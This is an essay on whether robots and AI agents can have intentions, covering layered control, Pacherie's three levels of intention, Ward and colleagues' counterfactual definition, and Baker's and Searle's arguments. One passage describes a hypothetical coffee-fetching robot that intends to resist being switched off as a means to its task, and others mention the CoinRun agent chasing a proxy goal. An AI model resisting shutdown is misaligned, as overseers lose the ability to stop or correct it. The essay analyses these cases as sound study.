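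*Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the same point about curiosity methods in general, which still rely on an engineered signal or generator to define what counts as progress. A defender of the robot's independence can reply that some design choices leave much more open than others. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prescriptive rules, which fix the content of a robot's behaviour, from sufficiently general heuristics, which fix only its form. "Recharge below 20%" is a prescriptive rule. A reward for novelty doesn't mention cups, tables or chargers, so its designers may be unable to predict which goals will result. Yet the paper also describes the most open-ended robots as having an assigned "meta-task", to learn as much as possible, and reserves the setting of final goals for human or full autonomy.

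People, like robots, didn't write their own measure of interest. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have given them some kind of intrinsic preferences. A child who rolls a cup across the floor, for example, never chose to find rolling interesting. A robot's measure differs in that somebody wrote it for a purpose.

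Users can also steer the goals a robot generates itself. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) gave a simulated arm spoken purposes such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". A language model identified the relevant objects, and the arm started near one of them. Its exploration reward gave equal weight to reaching situations in which its internal predictors gave different results, being within 15 cm of a relevant object, and lifting the object at least 5 cm. The researchers then tested it on 24 goals, such as pushing a cube to a certain place or putting it in a box. The arm learned to put the relevant cube in a box, which two methods without a purpose had not begun to learn, but it did somewhat worse with the other cube. Most conditions had only three training runs. Still, the role of each source is clear: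 the designers wrote the rewards, the user chose blue objects, the language model identified them, and the arm discovered how to move them.

Curiosity and instructions can also work together throughout training. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), ten robots learned to act on short commands while exploring out of curiosity. They practised 33% of the possible word combinations, but with all forms of curiosity switched on, they later achieved 85.1% of the goals they had not practised. Midway through training, the robots often behaved as if they were playing and did not achieve the goal in the command. By the end they reached their goals quickly and accurately, so commands seem to have influenced them more as they learned.

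### Three levels of intention in people

A person who brings a cup to the table also controls the action at three levels, according to Pacherie's *The phenomenology of action* (2008). At noon, a host decides that the red cup should be on the table for dinner. This distal intention ends her deliberation about what to do and prompts her to plan how. At six, she stands at the counter and decides to take that cup now. This proximal intention fits the plan to what she can see. Her motor intention sets the details of the movement. Its goal also affects her grip, since people hold a cup differently depending on whether they are going to drink from it or turn it upside down.

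Each intention gives rise to the next, more detailed one and remains active. Through the distal intention, the host keeps checking the plan and its side effects against her reasons and values. Through the proximal intention, she does the same for the immediate situation. The motor intention produces corrections that are too fast for conscious control. Some actions skip levels. A habit, for example, can start without a proximal intention, although the person may then notice what she is doing and decide whether to continue.

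Higher levels do not always control lower ones. In an experiment that Pacherie describes, people pointed at a green target. They had to follow it if it jumped, but stop if it changed colour, even if it also jumped. When it did both, within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, their hands followed it to its new position instead of stopping. Pacherie infers that motor intentions are not entirely under the control of proximal ones.

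A robot's layers of programs resemble Pacherie's model in several ways. In both the model and Zhang and colleagues' two-armed robot, the goal becomes more detailed at each step, and the higher levels keep working while the lower ones control movement.

Philosophers disagree about whether the lowest level should be called "intention", even in people. Pacherie grants that a motor intention is not a proposition and that people are mostly unaware of its content, but argues that it represents a goal and the means to it, and causes what it represents. Brozzo replies in *Motor Intentions* that some of these states don't meet the constraints on intentions, and accepts only a narrower set. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) also argue in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* against treating motor representations as just a kind of intention. Gomez and colleagues likewise kept their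 rules about intention out of their robot's finer model.

The comparison works less well at the highest layers. Pacherie's distal intention belongs to a network of the agent's own beliefs, desires and other intentions, whose concepts she can use in reasoning. The host can therefore notice that fetching the cup would wake the baby, and wait. The robot's highest layer is a purpose in the minds of its makers, and the next few may be separate programs that exchange only short messages. Its disposition to keep off wet floors didn't come from any plan of its own, and the layer that stores "cup on table" may have no information about why the floor matters. Human habits are a little like this, since a person's current intentions didn't create them either. But a person can usually reconsider a habit once she notices it, while a robot can reconsider a disposition only if its designers or its training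 gave it a way to.

### When the layers conflict

Suppose a householder asks a robot for the red cup on the far side of a freshly mopped kitchen. The robot rolls to the edge of the wet floor and stops. It stops there because it was instructed to fetch the cup but has a disposition, produced by training, to stay off wet floors. Nobody told it to stop, and stopping there is not one of its goals.

A method from robot control shows how this can happen. Hart and Grupen (2010), in *Learning Generalizable Control Programs*, combine two objectives by making one "subject to" the other. In simplified form,

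movement = m₁ + N₁m₂

Here m₁ is the movement that serves the more important objective and m₂ the movement that serves the other. N₁ removes from m₂ whatever would interfere with the first objective. Hart and Grupen used this for objectives such as reaching while keeping an arm in a good position. It would also work for the cup robot, with keeping a safe distance from the wet patch as the first objective and moving towards the cup as the second. If the patch is slightly to one side, N₁ removes the part of the movement that leads towards it, and the robot moves past. If the patch is straight ahead, N₁ removes all of m₂. Since the robot is already at a safe distance, m₁ is also zero, so the robot stands still.

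A robot can plausibly be said to intend the highest goal inside it, provided that this goal has some influence on what the robot does. On this view, the robot at the edge of the puddle still intends to bring the cup, just as a driver waiting at a red light intends to get home. The highest layer in the table is the maker's purpose, but it would be odd to say that the robot intends to be a useful product. The new instructions that π0.5 mostly ignored in Fang and colleagues' trials would not qualify as intentions, however high in the stack they were, because an intention has to guide planning or action.

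The robot's behaviour suggests instead that the intention belongs to whichever layer controls what it does, so the robot intends to stay off the wet floor. This avoids crediting it with intentions that its behaviour seems to contradict. But in Pacherie's pointing experiment, the motor level controlled the movement, and the natural description is that people intended to stop and failed. If the controlling layer always had the intention, a reflex or habit could never prevent anyone from doing what they intended. It is also unclear that either layer was in control in the kitchen, because the robot stopped as a result of both. The disposition alone would have let it wander around the dry half of the room, and the instruction alone would have sent it across the wet half.

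A third possibility is that the robot has several intentions at once. Rolf and Asada allow one active goal per subsystem, and Pacherie's three levels coexist by design. This is easy to accept when one goal serves another, as when the host intends to set the table and, as part of that, to pick up the cup. But neither getting the cup nor staying off the wet floor serves the other, and Bratman holds that it is a mistake to intend two things that one knows cannot both succeed. If the only route to the cup crosses the wet floor and the robot's map shows this, crediting the robot with both intentions would imply that it is irrational.

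It seems better to treat the wet floor as a limit on means. Bratman's traveller couldn't take the afternoon limousine because of his meeting, but he still intended to catch his flight. The disposition similarly rules out some routes to the cup, but the robot's intention, if it has one, concerns the cup. On this view, there can be several intentions along the chain from task to grip, but not every influence on the robot's movement counts as one.

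This account works only if the goal of bringing the cup is still active while the robot stands there. One robot might keep the goal in memory and set off again once the floor is dry. Another might conclude that the cup is unreachable and delete the goal, as a single-minded BDI program would. A third might have no stored goal, only a policy that makes it stop when it detects shiny tiles. The householder could not tell these cases apart by looking at the motionless robot.

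## Counterfactual tests of what a robot intends

An observer can test what the motionless robot intends by walking around the wet floor and moving the red cup from the counter to the table herself. If the robot then returns to its charger, it was probably trying to get the cup onto the table. If it still waits for the floor to dry and then drives to the empty counter, it was probably following a routine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to define intention formally.

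### Guaranteeing the outcome

In the simplest form of Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if that outcome were guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends them to grow. The definition covers what Anscombe called the intention with which something is done. Ward and colleagues set aside intentions for the future and the question of which actions are intentional.

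The test can distinguish two robots that behave identically. Each brings the red cup to the table, using time and battery charge that subtract 1 from the value of the result. The delivery robot gets 10 if the cup is on the table. The approval robot gets 10 if its user approves, which she does whenever she sees the cup there. Fetching is therefore worth 10 − 1 = 9 to either robot. The table below gives the value of idling when something else guarantees an outcome.

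| Guaranteed while the robot idles | Value to the delivery robot | Value to the approval robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The user's approval | 0 | 10 |
| The cup on the table | 10 | 10 |

If approval is guaranteed, idling is still worth nothing to the delivery robot, because the cup stays on the counter. The robot keeps fetching, so it did not intend to win approval. For the approval robot, idling is now worth 10 and fetching only 9. It stops fetching, so it did intend to win approval. Both robots intend the cup to be on the table, the delivery robot as an end and the approval robot as a means.

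Under this test, a robot does not intend the side effects of its actions, even those it foresees. Suppose the robots' wheels always wake the dog. If the dog were going to wake up anyway, idling would still be worth 0 to both robots, so neither intends to wake it, even if both can predict that they will. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurers were going to pay him anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The law can still hold a foreseen side effect against him as a lesser grade of intent, as Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*.

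The test counts means as intended, including some that nobody would have thought to ask for. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If it were certain that nobody would switch the robot off, an alternative plan without resistance would be just as good, so the robot intends to resist. No person gave it that goal, and it values staying on only because that lets it fetch the coffee.

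### Several outcomes, and chance

The simple definition fails when an agent acts for several reasons at once. Suppose the delivery robot carries a tray with a cup and a plate, each worth 10 once it is on the table. The trip is worth 20 − 1 = 19. If just one of the two items were guaranteed to reach the table anyway, idling would be worth 10. This is less than 19 whichever item is guaranteed, so the simple definition implies that the robot intended to deliver neither.

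Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make another action just as good. With the cup and the plate both guaranteed, idling is worth 20, so the robot intended both. They also require that no smaller part of the set be enough. Without this condition, a worthless paper napkin on the tray could be included in the set and count as intended. Their example is a donor who wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax. She intends all three, but not the charity newsletter that she receives as a result.

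Ward and colleagues also require the set of circumstances, which they call settings, to be as small as possible. This excludes circumstances in which the outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose a housemate takes the cup to the table on half of all evenings, and the robot can't tell in advance which ones. If the robot always sets off, the cup always ends up on the table, but on the housemate's evenings the robot makes no difference. Fetching is worth 9 and idling 5. If the cup were guaranteed to reach the table on the other evenings, idling would be worth 10. Extending the guarantee to the housemate's evenings would not change that value. The robot therefore intentionally causes the cup to be on the table only on evenings when the housemate would have left it on the counter.

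In simplified notation, the full condition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed in W)

EU is the expected total value to the agent, π is the policy it follows, and π′ is an alternative. Y is a set of outcomes, fixed at the values they would have under π, and W is the set of settings in which they are fixed. No smaller Y or W may satisfy the condition. For the approval robot, with approval as Y, the condition is 9 ≤ 10.

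A robot can pass this test without the kind of commitment Bratman describes. In his example of a video-game player with two linked targets, the test counts each hit as intended in the settings where it occurs, and there is no conflict because these settings never overlap. Bratman denies that the player intended either hit. A robot that recalculates its best action ten times a second can also pass the test without ever settling on a plan. Ward and colleagues answer worries about commitment by noting that a policy already covers the agent's future decisions. This shows what the robot will do, but it doesn't show that anything in the robot resists reconsideration.

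### What the definition corrects

Much of this comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which had already introduced sets of outcomes and the rule against larger sets than necessary. Its definition of intention has two stages. The first finds the variables that the agent intends to affect, using a comparison like the one above. The second takes the agent to intend the best value of those variables that it considers possible. This works well for a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation. She intended to affect whether the patient lived, and survival was the best result she considered possible, so she did not intend the death.

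Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition works less well when the best result is a matter of luck. Suppose the approval robot's user is pleased when she gets the cup, but on her birthday she is delighted whatever the robot does. The robot fetches the cup to affect her mood, and delight is the best mood that could follow. By the definition, the robot intends her delight, which it can't influence, and does not intend her ordinary pleasure, which is the reason it fetches the cup. Ward and colleagues point out both errors, using a program that recommends videos to a viewer who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Their own definition fixes particular outcomes in particular settings, so it gives the opposite, more sensible answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed some of the problem themselves. They remark that it seems odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win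 five million dollars, and that "hopes" would be a better word.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Their results allow a simple check on a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. A robot can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision to the outcome and from there to something the robot values. If scratches on the kitchen floor have no effect on anything the robot values, it can't intend to scratch the floor.

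The test can also exclude an outcome that the robot is rewarded for. Suppose a robot gets 10 for the cup on the table and another 10 for the approval that follows, and fetching the cup is worth 19. If the cup is guaranteed, approval follows and idling is worth 20, more than fetching, so the robot intends the cup. If only approval is guaranteed, idling is worth 10, less than fetching. Guaranteeing both also makes idling better than fetching, but guaranteeing the cup alone already does this, so the rule against unnecessarily large sets excludes the pair. By this test, the robot does not intend approval, although half its reward depends on it.

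Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case with this structure, in which a student wants good grades both for their own sake and for the job they will lead to. They capture the missing intention by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values about the grades from the grades themselves. Ward and colleagues keep the same rule, so their definition needs the same fix.

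Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on the choice of variables in the model. In one thought experiment, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intended to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if a single variable covers both, the bystander intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and suggest that the single variable suits someone who can't imagine the collision without the death. If a robot injures somebody, the engineer who builds the model could therefore settle whether the robot intended the injury by deciding whether "contact" and "injury" are separate variables.

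The result also depends on which alternative the robot's action is compared with. Suppose a robot delivers a cup to a table by the short route. It intends to deliver the cup if the alternative is idling, but only to save time if the alternative is a longer route that also delivers the cup. Both results seem right, because the first explains why the robot brought the cup and the second explains why it came that way. An investigator therefore has to specify which of these she wants to explain before applying the test.

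### From the robot's model to its behaviour

Ward and colleagues call this version of intention subjective because it uses the agent's own beliefs and values. They borrow a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm to show why beliefs matter. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he believed the pedestrian was someone else, so he did not intend this death.

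Engineers often can't read a robot's beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues also define intention behaviourally. An observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller change would have had this effect, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome.

They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it follows a best policy after every possible change to its environment. It must also keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. To see why the second condition is needed, suppose fetching the cup carries no penalty. With approval guaranteed, fetching and idling are both worth 10 to the approval robot. If it keeps fetching, it still behaves optimally, but an observer would wrongly conclude that it had not intended approval.

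Real robots are far from robustly optimal, which can mislead an observer in either direction. A robot may keep fetching after its user has approved in advance, and so seem not to intend approval, only because its training never included that situation. Another may freeze because a cup on the table makes the camera image unfamiliar, and it would then seem to have intended the cup to be there. This second error is a real risk with the vision-language-action models described earlier, whose success fell when testers replaced the instruction with a random sentence. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can count as having intentions under the behavioural definition, and they recommend it more strongly the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

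It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. A thermostat switches off the boiler if sunshine guarantees a warm room. If a change in behaviour is enough, the thermostat intended the room to be warm. But in the strict sense, a policy is a rule that maps readings to actions, and the thermostat's rule stays the same. So does the rule of any robot whose network is fixed after training. If the behavioural definition uses this strict sense, such a robot would have no intentions unless its engineers retrained it in the altered environment.

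These two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the end of the level. If someone hands the finished agent the coin, it keeps running, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. If the engineers had guaranteed the coin throughout training, running would have earned no extra reward and the agent would not have learned to do it, so by that test it did intend to get the coin. Testing the finished agent seems the better way to learn what it intends now, while retraining shows how the reward affected its development.

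### Tests on a game player and a language model

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to CoinRun by reinterpreting experiments that others had run. The agent that always ran to the end did so even with a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped travelling to the end when a coin was in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They admit that a full test would have to check every relevant set of outcomes, which is not feasible. Placing a coin within reach also does not quite guarantee that the agent gets it, because the agent still has to take it.

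Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by adding sentences to its prompts. In one test, a user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. The model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

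In another test, they told the model to get the user to say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a good choice when the user's question already mentioned one, but went on hinting at bananas when the question mentioned an apple. This is the most convincing of the tests because the apple result shows that the model was not just responding to any mention of fruit. In a further version, the model learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it, as expected if "monkey" was a means.

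The last test went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The definition implies that the model had intended to teach him how to make explosives, since it stopped once his knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the substance, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Alternatively, it may have recognised them all along, and the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. It would help to run a control like the apple, in which the user mentions C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If the model still refused, the guaranteed knowledge would not have caused the refusal.

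A physical robot raises a similar problem. The user has to let the robot know that approval is guaranteed, perhaps by saying "I'm happy already" before it sets off. If the robot then stops, it may be because approval is no longer at stake, or because it has learned to stop when somebody speaks. To tell these apart, the tester should also say something irrelevant in the same tone of voice and check that the robot carries on.

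### Learners that do not plan

The subjective version is hard to apply to model-free reinforcement learners, because they learn by trial and error which actions tend to earn rewards and have no model for predicting what an action will lead to. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that such learners can still have intentions. "System 1" is psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking, and "System 2" is their term for slow, deliberate thinking. Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists dispute this division, so their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

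Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition does not require planning. For a model-free cup robot, Ashton and Franklin would treat the reward for the cup being on the table as equivalent to wanting it there. During training, the robot often earned that reward after reaching for the cup, so reaching became more likely. This history serves as the belief, and the robot meets the last condition because it now reaches as a result of that history.

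People's habits give the argument some support. Philosophers commonly treat habitual actions as intentional, such as a driver changing gear without thinking about it. However, Ashton and Franklin rely here on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habit is intentional only if the person could become conscious of the intention or consciously formed a relevant one in the past. The driver once decided to learn to drive, but the robot never made such a decision, so this account of habits weakens their argument as much as it supports it.

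An obvious objection is that the robot doesn't represent outcomes. Its policy maps a camera image to a movement and need not represent the cup being on the table. Ashton and Franklin concede that they may be stretching the notion of belief, and that it seems contradictory to say an agent intends results it has no idea about. The apparent contradiction is stronger because Ashton had earlier held that an agent can intend a result only if the agent itself could foresee it, and had noted that model-free algorithms may not predict results at all.

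To get around this, Ashton and Franklin propose a test of disappointment, based on another of Duff's ideas, that an agent intends an effect if it would regard its action as a failure without that effect. Many reinforcement learners have a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. If the cup slips and the estimate falls sharply, the fall could count as disappointment. But the estimate is a single number, so the fall doesn't show which outcome the robot has missed. The estimate would also fall if the battery ran low or a chair blocked the way. The value function may not even match what the robot does. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the point that its critic valued most.

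Ward and colleagues' work offers a different reply. They cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which adapts nearly optimally to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, even if nobody built one in. If a supposedly model-free robot adapted that well, it would represent outcomes, and the objection would no longer hold. If it adapted less well, the proof that behaviour reveals subjective intention would not apply to it. Neither case provides what Ashton and Franklin want, which is an intention in a learner that has no grasp of outcomes.

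They end by suggesting, more cautiously, that model-free learners may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained them. This makes sense as an explanation of behaviour, because the training shows why the robot reaches for cups. It is less satisfying as an account of what the robot intends now. If its kitchen were demolished and its training data deleted, the robot would behave just as before, and it would be strange if its intentions had disappeared with the data.

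### Degrees of goal-directedness

Ward and colleagues' definition gives a yes or no for each outcome. A related line of research measures how strongly an agent pursues a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available abilities for a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

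R is how well the agent does, R₀ is how well it would do by acting at random, and R\* is how well it could do by making full use of its abilities. Suppose a cup robot delivers six cups out of ten. Random movement would deliver none, and separate tests of its driving and gripping suggest that it could deliver eight. Its goal-directedness is 6/8, or 0.75. A clumsier robot that could deliver only six would score 1 for the same result, because it would be making full use of its abilities.

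Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on building towers from simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to find the two tallest of up to five blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings varied slightly. Models could estimate a block's height fairly well by measuring it repeatedly when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when the estimate was only a step towards building a tower. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The tests date from March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The method could still be useful for robots, because it requires only that engineers can test the component skills separately.

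To use the formula, the experimenter must already know the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this knowledge is never objective. They examine a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is more goal-directed towards something the better it can be predicted by assuming that the agent is maximising that thing. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese scores high for the goal of getting cheese. But its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not go if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat. Each more detailed description is a different goal, and the mouse's path may fit them all.

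Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no end to such descriptions, but interventions can distinguish any two that predict different behaviour. To find out whether a robot intends the red cup to be on the table or just any cup, one can put a blue cup there and see whether the robot still fetches the red one. After enough such tests, the remaining uncertainty may not matter to the people in the house. Their other main objection, that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable with more than one agent, is harder to answer. If a second mouse wants the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Household robots work among people who react to them, so guaranteeing one outcome may change what everyone else does.

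Looking inside an agent can also help distinguish a mistaken belief from a missing goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with walls. They trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's errors therefore look like sensible steps based on a faulty map, although some would match by chance because there were only four possible moves.

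This comes close to testing subjective intention directly, because the reconstructed map stands in for the agent's beliefs. The evidence that the model uses the map is weaker. The reconstruction identified only about 70% to 75% of cells correctly. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity one layer at a time, at the positions from which they had read the map, its choice of moves did not change. The choice changed only when they altered all layers at once, at certain other positions.

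Arghal and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates means from ends. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always fetched the key. In another set, there was no door and the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. So it mostly treated the key as a means. However, 75% of its wrong moves in the grids without a door were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

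### The same verdict for every source

A robot may value having the cup on the table at 10 because its planner assigns 10 to whatever its user asks for, because its designers wrote 10 beside "bring cup", or because it learned a reward function from people's comparisons. If fetching costs 1 in each case, guaranteeing the cup would make idling worth 10 and fetching 9, so the robot intended the cup. The inequality includes the agent's values, policy and model of the world, but not the source of those values.

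The test can detect a further outcome that a robot values, but not the source of its goal, even when an instruction seems to leave a trace in what the robot intends. Suppose the instructed robot gets its 10 when its task list shows the request as complete. If its user ticks off the request while the cup is still on the counter, the robot stops, which shows that it intended to complete requests. A robot that had learned to value the cup itself would carry on. But designers could also train a robot to value completed requests, or write that goal on a list, and the test would give the same result as for the instructed robot.

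The test also doesn't establish whose intention is involved. Suppose the cup on the table is worth 10 to the householder, and the effort of asking for it subtracts 1. If the cup were going to be there anyway, staying silent would be worth 10 to her and asking only 9. So, by the same calculation as for the delivery robot, she intended the cup to be on the table. This result is compatible with two intentions, hers and the robot's, and also with hers alone, the robot being only the means, as a serving trolley would be.

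Before the test begins, someone has to specify which event in a model of this kind is a decision and whose values count. Nobody would model the trolley as making a decision, and people disagree about whether to model the robot that way. Followers of Dennett, who think a system has goals if treating it that way predicts its behaviour well, may say that a useful model settles the matter. Someone who thinks the robot only carries out its makers' intentions can use the same model and read the robot's "values" as a record of what its makers wanted.

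The test is more informative when the robot's intended outcomes differ from everyone else's. The householder wants a cup on the table, while the approval robot intends to win her approval, so its intention isn't a copy of hers. It may still be a copy of the designers' intention, if they chose approval as the reward. The robot that learned to bring the left-hand cup is different, because neither its designers nor its user wanted that. If it stops once the left-hand cup is guaranteed to be on the table, the test identifies an outcome that the robot intended and no person did. The test can't determine whether that intention is the robot's own, because the answer depends on what ownership requires, which the test doesn't cover.

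## The argument that a robot's intentions belong to its makers

When the trained robot goes after the left-hand cup, a counterfactual test can identify a goal that nobody meant it to have. Many philosophers would still deny that the robot has an intention of its own. People built it for their own purposes, so on this view its apparent thoughts and aims come from them.

### Borrowed meaning

A shopping list is about milk and eggs only because people use the words on it to stand for milk and eggs. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The shopper's thought that she has run out of milk seems to be about milk whether or not anyone interprets it. John Haugeland called this original intentionality, and John Searle called it intrinsic. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains that, in Searle's theory, the mind or brain has the basic kind of intentionality,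 and words get their meaning from it.

Searle thought that the symbols in a computer, like the words on the shopping list, mean something only to the people who use them. In his Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook while people outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes to those in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes back answers that look like a fluent speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't either. He thought that adding a camera and an arm would not produce understanding, because the man could be matching shapes that came from a camera without knowing it. On this view, the entry "red cup" in the robot's memory is about a cup for the engineers who read it, but not for the robot. Quillette's essay *Do Androids Dream?* (2025),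 published after Searle's death that September, uses the thought experiment and his concept of intentionality to distinguish AI computation from human thought.

Haugeland was less sure that a robot's intentions belong to its makers. People credit a book's claims to its author partly because the book cannot act on them or revise them. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when it met contrary evidence. This would suggest that the opinions were its own, and Haugeland found it hard to see what else original intentionality could require. Real robots can fall well short of this standard. The robot that closed its gripper where the salad dressing usually stood did not correct any opinion it may have had about the bottle.

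### Borrowed action

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes a parallel claim about agency, the capacity to act. On this view, designers fix a machine's purpose, so its acts extend their agency even when its behaviour surprises them. The robot that carries the cup would be a tool, like a stick for reaching high shelves but much more elaborate. Berkich gives the general form of such arguments: an original agent must have some property P, no machine can have P, and therefore no machine can be an original agent. The strength of the argument depends on which property is chosen as P.

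One candidate for P is freedom from someone else's control. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android that only carries out its programmer's plans. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* objects that this stretches the idea of programming. For the android to pass as a person, its programmer would have to see what it saw and send it instructions from moment to moment, whereas people normally write a program first and run it afterwards. The objection shows that the cup robot is not a puppet, but a mousetrap isn't one either. If the trap catches a mouse while the householder is asleep, she has still caught a mouse. A device can serve someone's intention without her controlling it at the time, so anyone who thinks the robot differs from the mousetrap needs to explain how.

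### Baker's argument

Lynne Rudder Baker proposed a different P, a first-person perspective. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues from three premises:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

It follows that machines are not agents. Baker treats the first premise as true by definition. An agent does not have to put its intentions into words, since someone can intend to reach a lecture on time without saying so.

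The second premise rests on Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention. He held that to intend something is to be disposed to think and endorse thoughts such as "I shall do A". He called the content of such a thought a practition, to distinguish it from a proposition. "I shall carry the cup to the table" is a practition and tends to bring about the action. "I will probably spill some tea" is also about something the thinker will do, but only as a prediction.

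Baker argues that no name or description can replace the "I" in such thoughts. Her example is J. Johnson, a New York millionaire whom kidnappers hit on the head and leave by a road in Vermont. He loses his memory, takes work on a sheep farm, and reads about the missing millionaire in the newspaper. He believes that J. Johnson is rich but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery at about the time the newspaper reports that Johnson's business has collapsed, and he comes to believe that he is rich and J. Johnson is poor. Since he can hold either belief without the other, a belief about oneself cannot simply be a belief about the person who has one's name. The same is true of intentions. If Jones intends to go home, he must think of the person who will go home as "I", and not just as somebody who happens to be Jones.

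Baker defends the third premise partly by arguing that no one could program a first-person perspective. A program works by rules, and she thinks no rule leads from facts about a person to that person's beliefs about herself. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he had killed Laius.

Baker's other argument concerns mistakes about oneself. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may actually be having a mild heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose pain it is. Baker thinks a computer's "I" is just another name for the computer and can therefore be misapplied, as names can. She imagines a computer that correctly answers questions about itself and about a second computer in the third person, but describes the second computer when the answers about itself require "I". She compares a computer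 that scans itself to a self-defrosting refrigerator, for which there is no difference between defrosting itself and defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

She concludes that machines can't behave intentionally at all. They can't lie, because lying requires an intention to deceive, and they can't make promises or be malicious.

The argument from Oedipus is weaker than it looks. Baker says that even people have no rule for reaching first-person beliefs, yet people reach them. To deny that machines could do the same, she has to assume that a machine can do only what a rule explicitly specifies. But the trained robot brings the left-hand cup even though no engineer wrote a rule for doing so.

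A robot can also be in much the same position as J. Johnson. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots receives the message "unit 7 has a loose wheel", but unit 7 has lost its number in a memory fault. It stores the message, keeps well away from any robot that might be unit 7, and continues at full speed. Then it reads the number on its own casing in a mirror and slows down. To explain the change, we have to say that the robot represented unit 7 as damaged all along but only now represents itself as damaged. Baker claims that no description of a computer's state ever needs this distinction.

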